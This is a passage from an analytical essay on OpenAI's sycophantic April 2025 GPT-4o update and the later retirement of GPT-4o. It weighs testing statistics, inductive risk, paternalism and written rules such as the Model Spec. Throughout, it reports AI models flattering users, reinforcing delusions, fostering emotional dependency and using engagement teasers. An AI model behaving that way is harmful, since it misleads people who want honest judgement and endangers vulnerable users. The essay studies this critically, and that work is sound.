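Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.00105, the trial needs about 112,000 people for each version, which would mean about 78 cases with the old version and 118 with the new one. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates, again assuming the update raises each by half.

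| Weekly rate before the update | People needed per version | Additional people affected among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 52,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.07% | 112,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.01% | 784,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001% | 7.8 million | 4,000 |

False alarms increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose the true rate is 0.04%, and the detector finds three quarters of the true cases but also wrongly flags 0.04% of other users. The measured rate is then 0.07%, and more than half of the people flagged are well. If an update raises the true rate by half, the measured rate rises only to 0.085%, and the trial needs about 540,000 people per version to detect the increase.

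OpenAI could have run a trial with 112,000 people on each version, since that is about 0.02% of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. It has said only that a "small number" of users took part in its test. But a larger trial would have helped only if OpenAI had counted signs of distress, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for them. A few days of testing would also miss harm that takes weeks to develop. Such a trial also exposes people to the harm it is meant to detect. In the example, about 39 more people would show signs of psychosis or mania so that the developer could learn of the risk to 280,000.

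OpenAI now partly avoids this problem by testing each version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. If an update raised the failure rate on such conversations from 20% to 30%, about 290 of them would be enough to detect it. On the mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grader judged 92% of the replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 to be compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version.

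These tests measure what the model writes, so they can't show how many people it harms, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. They also depend on someone's judgment of what a good reply is, and clinicians who rated replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

### How sure is sure enough

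Because a trial can be wrong in either direction, a developer must decide which mistake it would rather risk. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. In the best-known argument about it, *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) points out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

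Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) develops the argument using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. A false positive, which finds harm where there is none, leads to unnecessary regulation that costs industry money, while a false negative misses real harm and so damages people's health. With a given test, scientists can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Testing more animals would reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

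The 10,000-person trial shows how steep this tradeoff can be. The table compares two rules the developer might follow, assuming that a harmless update leaves the rate at 0.07% and a harmful one raises it by half.

| Rule | Harmless updates held back | Harmful updates held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back if the increase is statistically significant at the usual 5% level | About 2.5% | About 13% |
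| Hold back if the new version has any more cases than the old | About 45% | About 76% |

The first rule lets through most harmful updates, and the second holds back almost half of the harmless ones. Statistics alone can't determine which is better, because that depends on how bad each mistake is. A developer who uses the 5% level by convention has still, in effect, chosen to miss harm much more often than it raises a false alarm.

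Douglas describes a similar problem in the dioxin studies. Researchers typically gave each dose to 50 rats, too few to detect a 1 percentage point increase in cancer. When a study found no significant increase at the lowest dose, some scientists took this as evidence that the dose was safe. Others answered that the study might have been too small. Likewise, a developer who found no significant increase in distress among 10,000 users would have learned very little about whether an update was safe for 800 million.

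Inductive risk also arises when people classify the evidence, before anyone calculates a result. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined slides of the same rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The last team, which had seven members, settled its disagreements by majority vote. Pathologists will tend to underestimate the risk if they treat every borderline growth as harmless, and overestimate it if they treat every one as cancer. OpenAI's testers faced a similar choice when they had to decide whether a slightly odd tone was a matter of style or a sign of a serious fault.

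### Can the testers leave values to someone else?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be probable enough for a vet to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to vaccinate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give the wrong advice for one of the two decisions.

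Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so has again decided that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this one of the weightiest objections to his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas adds that scientists have already made risky choices about methods and borderline evidence by the time they report a result, and that the people who use the result may never learn of those choices.

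MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends a modern version of Jeffrey's position for risk assessors. They can use several methods rather than quietly picking one, show how the answer changes with each assumption, and pass the results to a formal analysis that makes the decision-makers' values explicit. He also reports the objection that Rudner's conclusion is undemocratic, because nobody gave scientists the authority to decide which consequences matter most. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but holds that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policymakers still can't avoid value judgments.

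Jeffrey's division of labour would suit OpenAI well. Its analysts and testers could have estimated the probability that HH had a serious fault, and the executives could have decided whether the risk was acceptable. A value judgment would still have been needed, but the people responsible for it would have made it. However, Jeffrey was thinking of hypotheses that many people might use for many purposes, whereas OpenAI knew that approving HH would release it to hundreds of millions of users.

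His vaccine example fits ChatGPT better. The same evidence might justify giving HH to someone debugging code but not to someone in a manic episode, and a single default model serves both. OpenAI has since begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models, which lets it demand stronger evidence for conversations where a mistake would be worse.

### The testers' unease against the A/B result

OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease against its users' approval. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, always flattery. Testers feel that something is off in 6 of the 10 faulty updates and in 18 of the 90 sound ones. When testers feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is therefore 6 in 24, or 25%.

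A good A/B result can raise that figure, because users tend to like flattery. Suppose 90% of the flattering updates and 60% of the sound ones do well in A/B tests, whatever the testers thought of them. Of the 24 updates that made the testers uneasy, 5.4 flattering ones and 10.8 sound ones would do well on average, so the chance of a fault rises to one third among updates that do well. When the fault is flattery, good A/B results are a reason to take the testers more seriously.

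Whether a one-in-three chance of a fault should stop a launch depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If *L* is the harm from launching a faulty update and *B* is the harm from blocking a sound one, holding the update back is better when *L*/3 is greater than 2*B*/3, or when *L* is more than twice *B*. A company that thought the two mistakes equally bad would be right to launch on the same evidence.

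Blocking a good update delays its benefits. HH improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, and hundreds of millions of people would have had to wait for that improvement. A developer who always deferred to the testers in this example would hold back 18 sound updates to stop 6 faulty ones. The people who missed out on better answers wouldn't know to complain, so they are easy to forget after a public failure like HH.

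But OpenAI could have held the update back for another week, without scrapping it, to find out what its testers had noticed. *B* would then have been the loss from a week's delay. *L* was also limited, because the company could withdraw a bad model and did so within days. But it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. If HH persuaded even a few people to stop taking medication they needed, *L* was probably well over twice the loss from a week's delay.

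OpenAI asked whether to withhold the update despite good results, which put the burden of proof on the testers. It could instead have asked whether to release a model that its own experts thought was off, when the only reason to release it was a small trial. The evidence is the same for both questions, but when it is inconclusive, the first leads to launching by default and the second to waiting.

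OpenAI's safety evaluations already made delaying a launch the default for some dangers. After the rollback, the company promised to let qualitative signals block a launch too, but it didn't specify how strong those signals have to be. A few testers' feeling that a model is slightly off might still not be enough.

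## The case for trusting what users say they want

A rule that lets a few uneasy testers block a model its users like means that OpenAI's staff decide what hundreds of millions of people get. Defenders of user approval think the users should decide. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason.

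Mill thought people care more about their own lives than outsiders do and know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. When the public interferes in someone's private affairs, he wrote, the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place. He also thought living in one's own way has value apart from its results.

This argument fits ChatGPT well. A woman who shares a chapter of her novel knows whether she is writing for publishers or for her grandchildren, but a tester reading the transcript may not. The people who judge the models may also want different things from them than other users do. Altman told reporters over dinner in August 2025 that he had felt "not an ounce" of grief at losing GPT-4o, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, wrote that he wouldn't know how to test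 a model for emotional nuance, because he mostly uses ChatGPT for research and coding. After the April rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit 500 million people across every culture.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism in 1972 as interfering with a person's liberty of action solely for that person's own good. On this definition, a model that criticises a business plan isn't paternalistic, since the user remains free to go ahead. Mill, too, thought it fine to reason or even plead with people, so long as nobody compelled them. The argument from liberty is therefore a weak defence of flattering someone who wanted an honest opinion. It is much stronger when an adult knowingly asks for a warm, validating companion and the company refuses. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a refusal can be paternalistic if it substitutes one person's judgement for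 another's on a matter that is the other's to decide.

OpenAI's staff had argued about this before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using an OpenAI model, and many of its customers fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought this too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they wanted. By September 2025 OpenAI had a slogan for the second view, which *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* gives as "Treat our adult users like adults", with the qualification that freedom should extend as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom.

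### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI tested its commitment to that principle when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT that day without notice, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Users filled a Reddit question session with complaints. The next day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for free users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

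Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman calling the sudden withdrawal of the old models a mistake, because people had come to depend on them in their work. The column advises AI companies to optimise for user control and, where they can't offer it, to at least be open about which model is answering.

OpenAI announced on 2 September that it might send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whatever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o. Later that month Turley confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation. Users had noticed that replies on emotional subjects no longer sounded like GPT-4o, and some started a petition against what they saw as another model impersonating it.

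In October, Altman said that paying adults would keep their access. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use some versions outside ChatGPT, and OpenAI has scheduled the last of these to shut down on 14 January 2027.

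OpenAI's announcement said that newer models included what people liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The announcement did not mention harm, but the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays that report, adds that a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

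The charge of paternalism depends partly on which reason weighed more. Dropping a product because few people use it is an ordinary business decision, while dropping it to protect users from themselves is paternalistic, though lawsuits also give the company a selfish motive. Many people lost GPT-4o for the sake of others, since the model had done them no harm. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it also restricts people it isn't meant to protect, as a ban on making cigarettes restricts the manufacturers. Impure paternalism needs a stronger justification because those people get nothing in return.

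### How many people wanted it

The 0.1% figure understates the demand for GPT-4o because free users couldn't choose the model. According to a petition launched on 2 February, the system had also been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, as The Decoder points out. The 0.1% figure still counts against the idea that most people missed the model, since on the same assumption 98% of paying users didn't open it on a given day.

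In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University coded 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days of the Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as treating it as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. About 59% matched none of Lai's ten categories, so attachment appeared in about two thirds of the posts that matched any. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were collected under a protest hashtag, so these percentages can't show how many of GPT-4o's users felt attached to it.

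Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights, consent or fair treatment (27.7%, compared with 14.9% of other posts). Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". The link is partly built into the categories, since writing that a company forced a model on you is already close to a complaint about rights. Even so, it suggests that many protesters objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to losing the model.

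A larger study supports this. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with a small language model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could have two reasons. These posts are much richer evidence than a thumbs-up because the protesters said what they valued and why they thought they were owed it, and others can dispute those reasons.

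Some users described help that is hard to dismiss. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. A Reddit user credited it with getting them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. Autistic users had relied on it to sort out their emotions and put thoughts into words, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) that cites Forbes.

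Neither these accounts nor the reports of harm can be used to calculate a rate. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion, most of them involving GPT-4o, but people who write to a victims' group are as self-selected as people who sign a petition. The trials that found no lasting average benefit from sustained conversation with AI don't refute Estrella, because an average can hide both lives saved and lives ruined.

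### Did the model create the demand for itself?

In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic named Terre argued that the movement was evidence of the problem because GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it shaped their behaviour, leading them to resist its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison of GPT models, likewise suggests that research on attachment to companion chatbots would support reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. If the product produced the approval, a developer can learn little from it about what people would have wanted without the product.

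Defenders can answer that experience shapes all tastes. People learn to love their religion, their profession and their spouse by spending time with them, and nobody treats the resulting loyalty as worthless. Grief is compatible with good judgement, since people grieve for things that were good for them. Terre's argument may also be impossible to refute, because both dislike of GPT-4o and love for it would count as evidence against the model.

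A taste may be healthy rather than manipulated if people would still endorse it once they understood how they came by it. A user who learned that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on people's choices between replies might feel either flattered or used. Another test is whether the taste lasts after time away from the model. By October 2026, eight months after the retirement, 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition, most of which had arrived around the January announcement. A supporter was still campaigning for OpenAI to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. Some people's attachment had clearly outlasted their access, but those who had changed their minds or felt relieved had no reason to post about it.

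### Wanting to want something else

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Dworkin based his account of autonomy on people's capacity to reflect on their desires and either accept them or try to change them in light of what they value. A user who gives a ChatGPT response a thumbs-up has expressed a desire like the one for the cigarette, but hasn't indicated whether they endorse that desire.

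Altman drew the same distinction in an August 2025 post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces. He wrote that it would be bad if people thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". He added that it would also be bad if a user wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that treating adults like adults would sometimes include pushing back to make sure they were getting "what they really want".

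A defender of user choice would worry about appeals to what users "really want". Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to know what other people's real selves want can ignore what they actually say. A company that sells companionship and one that refuses to could both claim to give people what they really want.

The defenders can better respect these second-order preferences by asking users what they are. Dworkin's own example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. A user could likewise tell ChatGPT to limit her to half an hour a day, or to criticise her drafts even when she complains. A model that held her to such an instruction would be overruling her on her own authority, as the crew did with Odysseus.

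Letting users set limits for themselves in advance helps only those who notice the problem in time and whose product keeps to the limits. The Times reports that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when responding to feelings of addiction to chatbots. A company that measures daily use also has little commercial reason to make these limits strong.

### What the users knew

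Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is only a risk and there is time to speak, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect.

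People who used HH in April 2025 were like Mill's man who didn't know the bridge was unsafe. Nobody had told them that the model had learned to please them, so their approval can't count as consent to being flattered. But the subscribers who went back to GPT-4o after August had read about the sycophancy, and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. They were adults who paid for the model and picked it from a menu, knowing roughly what they were choosing.

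Their consent still wasn't fully informed. A user might know that GPT-4o had harmed a small share of people but not whether she was one of them, and someone losing touch with reality would have trouble finding out. Altman said at the time that a very small percentage of people had intense relationships with the models, but a user couldn't judge her own risk from that.

Defenders would reply that adults constantly accept such risks, for example when they drink or take up climbing, and that the remedy for missing information is a warning. When a warning can't reach someone, Mill's exception for delirium allows intervention for that person. OpenAI came close to this when it switched sensitive conversations to another model, since the original stayed available for everything else. But the switching also affected people who were merely sad, whether or not they had accepted the risk. OpenAI retired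 the model anyway, perhaps because the narrow measure had failed or because it was cheaper to protect everyone in the same way. It has published no figures that would show which.

### People who never choose

Most people never open the settings. Willison notes that a year after GPT-4o's release, when ChatGPT's menu still listed many models, plenty of users stayed on it because it was the default. Somebody has to pick a model for them, and can't defer to their choices if they haven't made any. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made this point in 2003 about a cafeteria, whose manager has to put the food in some order even though the order affects what people eat.

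A defender could say that the manager should choose whatever most customers would pick if asked. That keeps users' preferences as the standard, but it requires guessing what people who have expressed no view would say. OpenAI used the A/B test to make that guess, and the test favoured HH.

Alternatively, the company could ask everybody. ChatGPT could show each new user a candid and a warm reply to the same question, explain the drawbacks of each, and require the user to pick one before continuing. It would make sense to ask again later, because new users have little idea how they will feel about either style after six months. Many people would rather have a sensible default, though, and a developer who makes them choose anyway has decided that choosing is good for them.

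### The personality menu

OpenAI's main answer to the dispute was to let users choose. It had promised several default personalities after the April rollback, and by the end of 2025 people could pick from options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The January announcement also mentioned controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These choices help people who know what they want, since the bereaved man and the novelist with a deadline no longer have to use an assistant with the same personality.

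When users can choose a personality from a menu, the developer still makes much of the value choice by setting the default. Suppose that, if asked, 40% of users would choose a warm assistant and 60% a candid one, but only 10% ever open the settings. With a warm default, 94% of users end up with the warm version, made up of the 90% who never open the settings and 40% of the rest. With a candid default, 96% end up with the candid version. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, yet in each the developer could report that more than 90% of people "use" the personality it chose for them.

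OpenAI also decides which behaviors users can unlock, and its rules may be right. It says that its model won't flirt much by default but should if an adult asks, and that it shouldn't by default explain how to commit suicide but should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide. It also decides what the labels mean. A user who selects "friendly" has asked for a tone, but not obviously for fewer objections to her plans. If that setting also makes the model give way more easily, she gets sycophancy she didn't choose.

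Users keep running into these limits. In a July 2026 statement, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of GG, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so that people could run it without the company. Altman had called that version too sycophantic. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes, and *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked for them to remain available alongside the new one.

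### Deference as a position

Trusting what users say they want is itself a value choice, and the case for it combines two claims. The first is that people usually judge their own good better than a company does. Evidence could undermine this claim, for instance if expert reviewers predicted users' later regrets more accurately than the users did. The second is that an adult's choice should stand even when it is mistaken. Evidence of regret could not refute this claim, because it concerns who has the authority to decide. Mill held both. Anyone who relies on the second must accept that some people will choose an assistant whose flattery leads them to serious losses, and must think this better than having a company overrule them.

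A developer who defers to users also has to say which users. OpenAI could have described both launching HH and rolling it back as listening to users, meaning the A/B testers in the first case and the loudest critics in the second. In February 2026 one protester wrote that "the people have already decided" what should happen to GPT-4o, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. If the majority decides, OpenAI's 0.1% figure justified retiring the model. But if each adult decides for herself, the majority's indifference was no reason to take the model from the rest, though it may have been a reason to charge them what it cost to run.

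Respecting a choice is also different from cultivating it. Mill's principle would allow a bartender to serve an adult who orders a drink, but it gives the bartender no reason to adjust the recipe each week until customers order more. The argument for user choice therefore supports keeping GPT-4o available to informed adults who ask for it, perhaps at a higher price and with a plain warning. It gives much less support to the April update, in which OpenAI used some users' thumbs-up ratings to train a model and then made it the default for everyone, including people who had never rated a reply.

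## Ways of making the value choice openly

A company has to pick some default for people who never rate a reply, but it can make its reasons public and let others dispute them. Since the rollback, OpenAI has expanded its written rules, said that a model's behaviour can block the model's launch, promised longer-term measures of success, and asked the public how its models should behave. Users, bereaved families and state governments have also sued the company. The table compares these remedies by whether anyone has stated the value behind the decision, whether people outside the company can contest it, and whether that value prevails when it conflicts with the success metric.

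| Remedy, as of October 2026 | Is the value stated? | Can outsiders contest it? | Does it override the metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Yes, often in detail | They can object, but the developer decides | Only if somebody enforces them |
| Launch reviews that cover behaviour | Partly, with no published pass mark | Hardly, since the reviews are internal | OpenAI says so, but has named no case involving flattery |
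| Long-term measures and expert councils | Only in general terms | The chosen experts can, when asked | Unknown |
| Public input | Yes, in participants' own words | Yes, on topics the developer picks | No, it is advice |
| Lawsuits | In statutes, and eventually in rulings | Yes, and plaintiffs can demand documents | Possibly, but only after harm |

### Written principles

OpenAI's written rule against flattery didn't stop the April update, but it let critics such as Steven Adler point out that the company had broken its own standard. That is harder to dismiss than a complaint based on the critics' standards. One reason OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives for publishing the rules is that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

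In the same post, OpenAI accepts much of the argument that metrics can't settle questions of value. It says that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions, and that a model can't work out which tradeoffs to make from intelligence alone. It adds that staff agree more often than they expected when they have to write a tradeoff down precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. In April 2025, nobody seems to have written down the tradeoff between users' approval and the rule against sycophancy that precisely.

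In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to the Spec, at the "root" level that neither users nor developers can override. It bars the model from pursuing goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) illustrates the rule with a user on the free plan who is short of money, needs quick coding hints and is curious about upgrading. The approved reply offers a comparison and suggests that the free plan may be enough, while the rejected one urges the user to upgrade, so the published rule puts the user's interests ahead of a sale.

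The October list of forbidden goals doesn't mention engagement, though OpenAI said the list was incomplete. By March 2026 OpenAI was describing the section as a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's post doesn't explain how to tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time, so a product team that believes people come back because ChatGPT is useful could classify nearly all of their time as beneficial.

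The rule also mainly governs what goals the model may have, whereas the April problem came from how OpenAI chose between models. Engineers could pick whichever candidate brought the most users back, and that model might keep users talking without having that as a goal. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so a rule for the people who run A/B tests would have to be written somewhere else.

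OpenAI also wrote down some assumptions about what is good for users. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". The assistant may push back politely on a request that conflicts with the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. By default, it should assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity. This resembles a short objective list, except that a user can override it with an instruction or even a hint. Someone who shares a business plan without saying what kind of answer they want should therefore get a frank one, whereas a model trained to earn thumbs-up may flatter them instead.

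In October 2025 OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Avoiding sycophancy remained a default that users can change, so an adult may ask for flattery, but not for a companion that talks them out of seeing their friends. Someone who agrees with Mill might object that OpenAI has drawn this line on the user's behalf, but the text is public, so they can quote what they object to. The section is also likely to conflict with the return rate, because lonely people may use a model less if it encourages them to phone a friend.

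Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone may want working code without wanting to learn programming. This is a fuller answer than "healthy engagement", and it puts people's considered preferences ahead of those inferred from their clicks.

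Stating the value does not put it into the training score. When Anthropic's researchers tested one of the company's reward models, they found that it neither favoured nor penalised replies that risked distorting users' beliefs or judgement. The return rate doesn't show whether a model meets Anthropic's standard either, since it counts compulsive and valued visits alike.

OpenAI also says that if training produces behaviour that breaks the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec could loosen a rule to fit the model, but it is better than what happened in April, when OpenAI in effect suspended its rule against sycophancy without telling anyone. If the company decided to allow more flattery, it could change the public document, and outsiders could compare the old text with the new.

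That safeguard works only if someone checks models against the text. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of models against their makers' own published rules. One model writes prompts to test each rule, the tested model answers them, and a judge model decides whether the answers comply. The audit covered 16 models from six companies, and Anthropic's followed their rules most closely. In the main comparison, the researchers used each company's model as both candidate and judge, to see whether the company's rules, its model's behaviour and its model's reading of the rules agree. A model that flatters users but doesn't recognise flattery would do well on this test, so agreement is weaker evidence than a high score from an independent judge.

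OpenAI released its own tests, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. They are designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples of each. OpenAI reports broad improvement from one model to the next, and acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

Users notice many differences in behavior that are too small for either document to settle. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed the tone of its everyday "Instant" models four times between 22 January and 16 March 2026. It made them more conversational, then more measured and grounded, then less inclined to add caveats, and finally less prone to teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The notes record no revision of the Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, and all four versions may have complied with it. Whoever tuned the models still had to decide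 how warm the default should be.

The teasers are a small but awkward piece of evidence, because they are a familiar way to keep people reading and the model used them months after OpenAI adopted "No other objectives". OpenAI didn't explain where the habit came from. The model may have picked it up from internet text in its training data, or training on users' reactions may have rewarded it. In either case, OpenAI noticed the habit and reduced it, and a written standard is supposed to make that kind of correction possible.

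### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised changes that addressed the central problem in the April failure. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, allow behaviour concerns to block a launch despite good A/B results, and run sycophancy evaluations so that decision-makers would not have to rely only on testers' impressions to detect flattery.

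When it launched GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that fewer than 6% of the model's replies were sycophantic on prompts designed to draw out flattery, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Because of how the prompts were chosen, these rates don't measure how common flattery is in ordinary use, but they do allow a comparison between versions, which OpenAI didn't have when it released HH.

Developers who measure a sycophancy rate still have to set a limit for it. Suppose one candidate model gives sycophantic replies to 5% of the test prompts, and another does so for 8% but has a return rate two percentage points higher. If the limit is 6%, the second candidate fails regardless of its return rate. If the limit is 10%, both pass, and developers will probably choose between them by return rate. OpenAI's announcements don't give a limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a poor sycophancy result would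 block the release of a popular model or only be weighed against other metrics.

Outside testers have partly confirmed the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5's specific advice but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. A launch test that examines one reply at a time could miss the same problem, because encouragement that is harmless in a single reply may be harmful when repeated many times.

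It is hard to tell whether the new policy has ever stopped the release of a flattering model. OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 don't mention an update held back for sycophancy, but they would be unlikely to list a model that was never released. The nearest case is from June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags", which the notes don't define. There is no public example of OpenAI acting before release on a warning sign it hadn't measured, which is what the April episode called for.

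Other parts of the May promise are easier to check. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It has announced many small changes since. In June 2025 it warned paid users that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might occasionally reduce audio quality and produce sounds resembling adverts or background music. The notes on the four changes of tone in early 2026 describe only improvements, so users couldn't have learned from them whether a more conversational default also agreed with people more often.

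OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before launch and give direct feedback. The release notes don't mention such a phase for any later update. Volunteers could give more detail than a thumbs-up does, for example by explaining that a model is pleasant but slightly creepy. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so their feedback would be a poor guide to how the model affects someone who is unwell.

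### Longer-term measures and expert councils

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The company could test this by asking people what they came for and whether they got it, then checking whether people succeed more often with versions they finish with sooner. But OpenAI also treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and its post doesn't explain which standard takes priority when a user solves a problem in one visit and stays away for a month.

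The company turned to experts for some judgements that usage data can't supply. In the same post, it said it was setting up an advisory group of specialists in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction, in addition to the physicians who had helped write its scoring guides. By the autumn it had formed a council of outside experts.

Such a council can speak with authority on what tends to make a delusion worse, but its members have no special authority on how much flattery to accept in exchange for a gain in mathematics, or on whether adults should be free to choose a companion that is bad for them. Whoever selects the members and decides what to ask them therefore largely makes the value choice.

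When a company consults its advisers also matters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had decided to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT soon, and that it would ask its new council how this might affect their well-being. Advisers consulted after the decision can improve the warnings and age limits, but they are in a weaker position to say no, because the company would then have to take back something it had already announced. A council that could delay a launch until it had answered would be closer to the safety evaluations that already block releases.

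### The memos of October and December 2025

Within months of stating its values, OpenAI was under competitive pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff and wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

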